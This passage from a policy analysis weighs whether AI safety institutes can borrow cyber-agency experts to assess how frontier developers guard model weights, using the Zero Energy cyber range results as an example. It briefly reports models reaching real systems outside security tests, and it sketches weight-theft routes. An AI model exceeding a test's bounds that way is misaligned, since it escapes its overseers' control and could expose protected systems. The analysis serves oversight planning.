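| Is there legal access? | By agreement with the company | Yes, including documents and premises | Yes, through the regulators' powers over financial firms | In the UK and US, only with consent; in the EU, to documents and models |
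| Can the state withhold a licence or market? | Yes, by telling operators to stop buying | Yes, Ofcom can restrict a company's right to operate | Yes, banks need authorisation | No general licence; the EU can restrict sales |
| Is the company domestic? | No, but it had a British subsidiary | The networks are in Britain | The firms operate in Britain | Mostly American |
| Is the technology stable? | Partly; new versions kept appearing | Fairly; the code phases in measures over four years | Fairly; most weaknesses are familiar ones | Models change within months, the networks around them more slowly |

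The largest difference between the UK AI Security Institute and the telecoms and bank supervisors is legal access. The institute could not require a developer to undergo a CBEST-style test, or to include the systems that hold its model weights in one. The inspection power proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could bring Britain's access to AI developers closer to Ofcom's access to telecoms companies.

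The Huawei centre shows that a company can voluntarily grant extensive access if it has enough to lose. Huawei let vetted examiners read its source code because it wanted to keep selling to British operators. A frontier developer might accept a similar team to secure government contracts or access to the EU market. But Britain is a small part of an American developer's business, and the US government could object to foreign officials studying the company's defences. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London, although its parent company is American.

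An AI version of the centre would also need a different task. The Banbury team looked for flaws in the products Huawei sold, and did not test whether someone could steal secrets from Huawei. A team at an AI developer would have to examine the developer's own servers, staff access and buildings. It would also face a problem similar to the one with Huawei's source code, because it would need to confirm that the systems it inspected were the ones holding the weights and that no other copies existed.

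Private testers could look for weaknesses in an AI developer's passwords, helpdesks and network separation with much the same methods they use at a bank. These weaknesses matter whichever model the company is guarding, so rapid change in AI models is less of a problem here than for tests of what a model can do, which may be out of date when the next model arrives. The testers would need to learn how the developer moves model weights between training, research and customer service, and to repeat the test when it builds a new data centre or gives AI agents more access to its systems.

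The three arrangements offer much less evidence about the top of RAND's scale. Huawei's worst flaws and most of the banks' weaknesses were ordinary ones that many attackers could exploit. None of the published results shows that a company could keep out a leading state's best hackers, even where the examiners had top-level clearance or years of access.

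## Whether borrowed expertise can fill the gap

On the most hopeful view of lending, an official can judge a developer's defences without having a state's hackers on the payroll, because another part of the government already employs them. This argument has five premises:

1. The missing knowledge exists in the cyber agencies.
2. The agencies can spare enough of the people who have it.
3. Their mandates let those people work on the official's case.
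4. They can share what they know in a form the official can use.
5. The official's own colleagues know enough to question the result, and have the means to act on it.

All five conditions have to hold in the same case. All six agencies' mandates allow them to advise an AI body, but none includes checking how well frontier developers guard their models. Secrecy rules often let an expert use secret information to decide where to look, but seldom let an official cite it against a developer.

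### What the agencies know

The cyber agencies' staff have seen state operations that never became public, and no university or private company can fully replace that experience. But they know attackers better than they know AI companies. Someone who has spent ten years tracking foreign hackers may not know how often engineers copy a model's weights between groups of servers during training. The regulators and institutes that borrow these staff can supply some of that knowledge. The technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, have experience from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories, according to AISI's website.

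The premise that borrowed expertise can fill the gap is weakest at level 5, the top of RAND's scale, where even RAND's experts disagreed about what would work. An official who borrows one of the country's best specialists still may not get a reliable answer about that level.

### What the borrowers have to spend

| Borrowing body | Annual budget | Planned or proposed | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025–26 | £60 million a year until 2029–30 | About 200, more than 100 of them technical |
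| CAISSI | $10 million | $20–27 million | Small teams; total unclear |
| EU AI Office's safety unit | No separate public figure | Unclear | 36 in July 2026 |

The British figures come from the institute's parent department, DSIT (2025), which described the planned funding as enough to maintain current operations. That leaves little obvious room for a new team to inspect developers' defences. The institute's staff have so far worked mainly on models, testing more than 30 by the time of DSIT's 2025–26 annual report.

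ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI receives about one-eighth as much funding as its British counterpart. The think tank IFP puts CAISSI's 2026 funds closer to $15 million because it counts a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP's cost model uses a figure of about $350,000 a year per technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing power.

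IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that a version able to do all the tasks assigned to it in the AI Action Plan would need $84 million. The $26 million centre could not actively help protect developers' intellectual property from security threats. IFP wants Congress to spend more, so it has a reason to estimate high, but its lower estimate is close to the $27 million the White House requested for 2027. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year. The amendment that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, withdrew would have raised this to $100 million, according to Roll Call.

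IFP also considered whether CAISSI could make up the difference with unpaid postings from other agencies. It called these and similar stopgaps "piecemeal solutions" that would not be enough even for the minimal centre.

CAISI can't easily draw on expertise from NIST, its parent agency, either. CyberScoop reported that a NIST office working on IT measurement, testing and standards lost about 89 employees in a year, leaving 289. According to NIST, the centre has its own cyber security experts. But it hires only US citizens, and it is a small organisation that would lose experienced people under the reported plan to move three senior officials to the White House.

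### What the lenders can spare

A government would need a modest number of people. If it tested five developers once a year, using ten testers for four weeks each time, the testing would take 200 person-weeks a year, or the work of four or five full-time staff. A few others would have to read documents, question the developers' engineers and check repairs.

*Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since President Trump returned to office. That implies that roughly 2,000 remain, which on paper is easily enough to supply the testers. But the testers would have to be able to imitate a foreign intelligence service, and a cyber agency most needs people with that skill during a serious attack. The Democratic lawmakers who asked Congress's audit office to investigate the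 cuts wrote that little is known about how CISA has replaced the knowledge it lost.

CISA is recruiting again. In September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance, and the acting director, Nick Andersen, was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). In October, the agency set out a year-long review of its services, with a sharper focus on threats to critical infrastructure (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). A posting to CAISSI would compete with those priorities, and new recruits could not immediately replace an experienced specialist on loan.

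The NCSC's capacity is harder to judge because no reliable recent staffing figure is available. It opened in 2016 with roughly 700 people. Demand for its help is growing. On November 3 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months, because AI makes it much easier to find and exploit flaws that organisations have long tolerated (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

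The NSA probably has the most specialists to draw on, although its staff numbers are secret. Its director now has to assess frontier models too, so CAISI would be competing with the NSA's own AI work for those specialists.

Still, the agencies have good reasons to lend staff. Those staff would learn early what new models can do, and a foreign service that stole a strong hacking model would add to the attacks the agencies already struggle with. For these reasons, a long-term loan of two or three people looks reasonable, but a plan that depends on the NCSC sending a dozen specialists at short notice does not, because a wave of attacks could easily keep them all at the agency.

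### The intelligent customer

If the expert does arrive and finds a weakness, the official's colleagues need to know enough to use the finding. In nuclear regulation, an organisation with this kind of knowledge is called an "intelligent customer".

In Britain the idea applies to companies that run nuclear sites and hire contractors for much of the work. The company must understand why it needs the contractor, specify the task, supervise the work and review the result technically. It remains responsible for safety. British inspectors who audited the Dounreay nuclear site in 1998 found that its operator had become so dependent on contractors that its own management and technical staff were poorly placed to dismantle the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies a similar rule to regulators, which may take outside advice but must keep enough competence of their own to assess it and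 make an informed decision.

An intelligent customer doesn't have to be able to do the expert's job. For an AI body that assesses developers' defences, the minimum would probably be a few people who can:

- Trace where the weights are at each stage, from training to customer service, and identify every system and group of employees with access.
- Turn a claim such as "safe from hostile states" into a question that someone can test, with a named class of attacker and a list of attack routes.
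- Read a test report and notice what the testers never tried.
- Judge whether a proposed repair would remove the weakness.

The NCSC might tell the institute that a thief could copy a developer's weights through the network its technicians use to manage servers. The developer might reply that it has limited all outgoing connections to 100 kilobits a second. At that speed, copying two terabytes of weights would take about five years.

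That may be an excellent answer. An official with the right background would ask whether the limit covers the management network, who can switch the limit off, and whether an attacker could shrink the file first or carry it out on a disk. The official might discover that the NCSC had examined the servers before the developer introduced the limit. An official without that background can only accept the developer's reply or ask the NCSC for another opinion, and can't tell whether the developer or the NCSC is out of date. That official also couldn't write a requirement for the developer or check that it had been met.

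Staff at a borrowing body need technical knowledge, but they also need the authority to refuse a lender's advice and a way to make the developer respond. NIST had a cryptographer who asked the right question about the NSA's random number generator, and it published the standard anyway. Of the three borrowing bodies, the UK institute has the largest technical team but can't compel a developer to fix anything. The AI Office can compel fixes but has far fewer people, and CAISSI lacks both the staff and the powers.

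### The Zero Energy test

The UK institute gave its clearest public demonstration of in-house skill on December 1, 2026, when it published results from Zero Energy, a "cyber range" test in which an AI model tries to break into a simulated company network.

Earlier ranges contained a deliberately planted route for the model to find. One of them, The Last Ones, required 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. For Zero Energy, the institute built a better defended network with no planted route, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. Three OpenAI models attempted it:

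| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

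The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute ran the test with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could get into any well-run company unnoticed.

The institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. This is close to what an intelligent customer does, because the institute decided what it needed, hired a contractor, asked the lending agency to check the plan and then signed the findings itself.

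But Zero Energy was a capability test. The institute knew every machine on the network because it had built the network, whereas an official assessing a developer sees only what the developer shows. The result is also a reason to be cautious about judging defences from a design. The institute's team knew the design thoroughly and had the NCSC's advice, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The setup error may partly explain why a model got through sooner than they expected.

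### AI attackers in place of scarce experts

If a model can break into a hardened network for $168, a government could use models to test developers' defences and borrow fewer people. The price has fallen quickly. In April, the software consultant Rob Bowley calculated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) that Mythos Preview cost about $2,900–3,500 for each complete success on The Last Ones, because it failed in seven of ten attempts. He estimated that a human expert would have cost $1,750–2,625. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra was beating a harder range for roughly the price of one hour of that expert's time.

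No government appears to have published a plan to test AI developers this way, but parts of the case for doing so already exist. AISI said in April that it would track how well AI performs in penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses) on real systems. Security specialists have built AI frameworks for such tests, and the NCSC has found criminals using those frameworks, as Martin reports.

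AISI used frontier models to probe its own cloud systems and found several settings that needed correcting. It got more conclusive results from the methods that took more human effort, in which engineers built a special automated test or a person directed the attack. Newer models may need less direction, but someone still has to decide what to attack and whether a reported weakness is real.

The savings would be greatest for repeated tests. A hundred runs at $168 each cost $16,800, so testers could repeat a test after every major change to a developer's network. They may also need to repeat it when a new model is released. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy and its successor always did, so a developer that had passed a test with the older model could have become vulnerable to the newer one without changing anything.

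A hundred failed attacks would also be better evidence than one, though not a hundred times better, since copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. The copies wouldn't have a foreign intelligence service's secret tools. An AI agent attacking a network also doesn't bribe an engineer, get a spy hired or pick up signals from hardware in the next building, and several of RAND's routes to stealing the weights rely on such methods.

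Cheaper testers don't solve the problem of access either, because a British or American institute would still need the developer's consent. The developer would have reason to hesitate. During security evaluations in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). If an agent testing the security of a developer's weights also went beyond its test, it could cause the weights to be stolen.

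Choosing a model for the tests is awkward because the models best at attacking systems come from the companies that officials want to assess. Testing Anthropic with an OpenAI model running on OpenAI's servers could reveal Anthropic's weak points to a competitor. Testing OpenAI with its own model would require some assurance that the model was performing as well as it could. In either case, the testers would need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Open-weight models avoid these problems but are less capable.

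Weaknesses must also be fixed once they are found. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offence is a technical problem and defence a political one. A model might find a dangerous connection overnight, but the developer's managers must then agree to close it, which might slow down their researchers.

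AI attackers could therefore take over much of the routine testing for ordinary software flaws and bad settings, easing the shortage at the lower and middle levels of RAND's scale. Specialists from the NSA or the NCSC could then spend their time on insiders, hardware and methods that only states use. The same models will also strengthen real attackers, so some of the time saved will go into defending against them. In its response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC said that the models' progress changes the risk for every organisation.

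### Borrowing, hiring and contracting

An AI body that needs security specialists can also recruit them permanently or pay a private company:

| | Speed | Independence | Lasting knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Days to months; fast only with an agreement already in place | Independent of developers, but not of the lending agency | Mostly leaves with the expert |
| Hiring | Months to years, including vetting | Independent of the lender; recruits may have ties to developers | Stays as long as the employee does |
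| Contracting | Often weeks, once a contract exists | The company may want developers as customers | Reports, logs and tools, if the contract requires them |

Hiring is the only one of the three that reliably produces an intelligent customer, but it is slow. Ofcom needed a little over two years to build its telecoms security team. Pay is another obstacle in the United States, where IFP bases its model on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and expects senior researchers to cost more. CAISI can also take on guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, but they too will eventually leave.

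Contracting works well for tasks that an official can describe precisely. It can also produce reusable tools, such as the cyber range that SpecterOps helped build for the UK institute. The Bank of England's scheme for testing banks with simulated attacks shows that private teams can find serious weaknesses without intelligence staff. Security companies that test developers for a government may also want those developers as clients. Avoiding this conflict of interest is one attraction of the American proposal to use federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Neither the companies nor the research centres would automatically have access to what the NSA knows.

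Borrowed experts bring recent knowledge of how states attack, which is hard to replace because even a permanent recruit from the NSA gradually loses it. But borrowing is a poor substitute for permanent staff, because the official needs someone to define the expert's task first and to check the developer's repairs after the expert leaves. By IFP's figures, five permanent specialists would cost CAISI about $1.75 million a year, more than a sixth of its current budget. The UK institute could probably employ a similar team for 2 or 3% of its budget.
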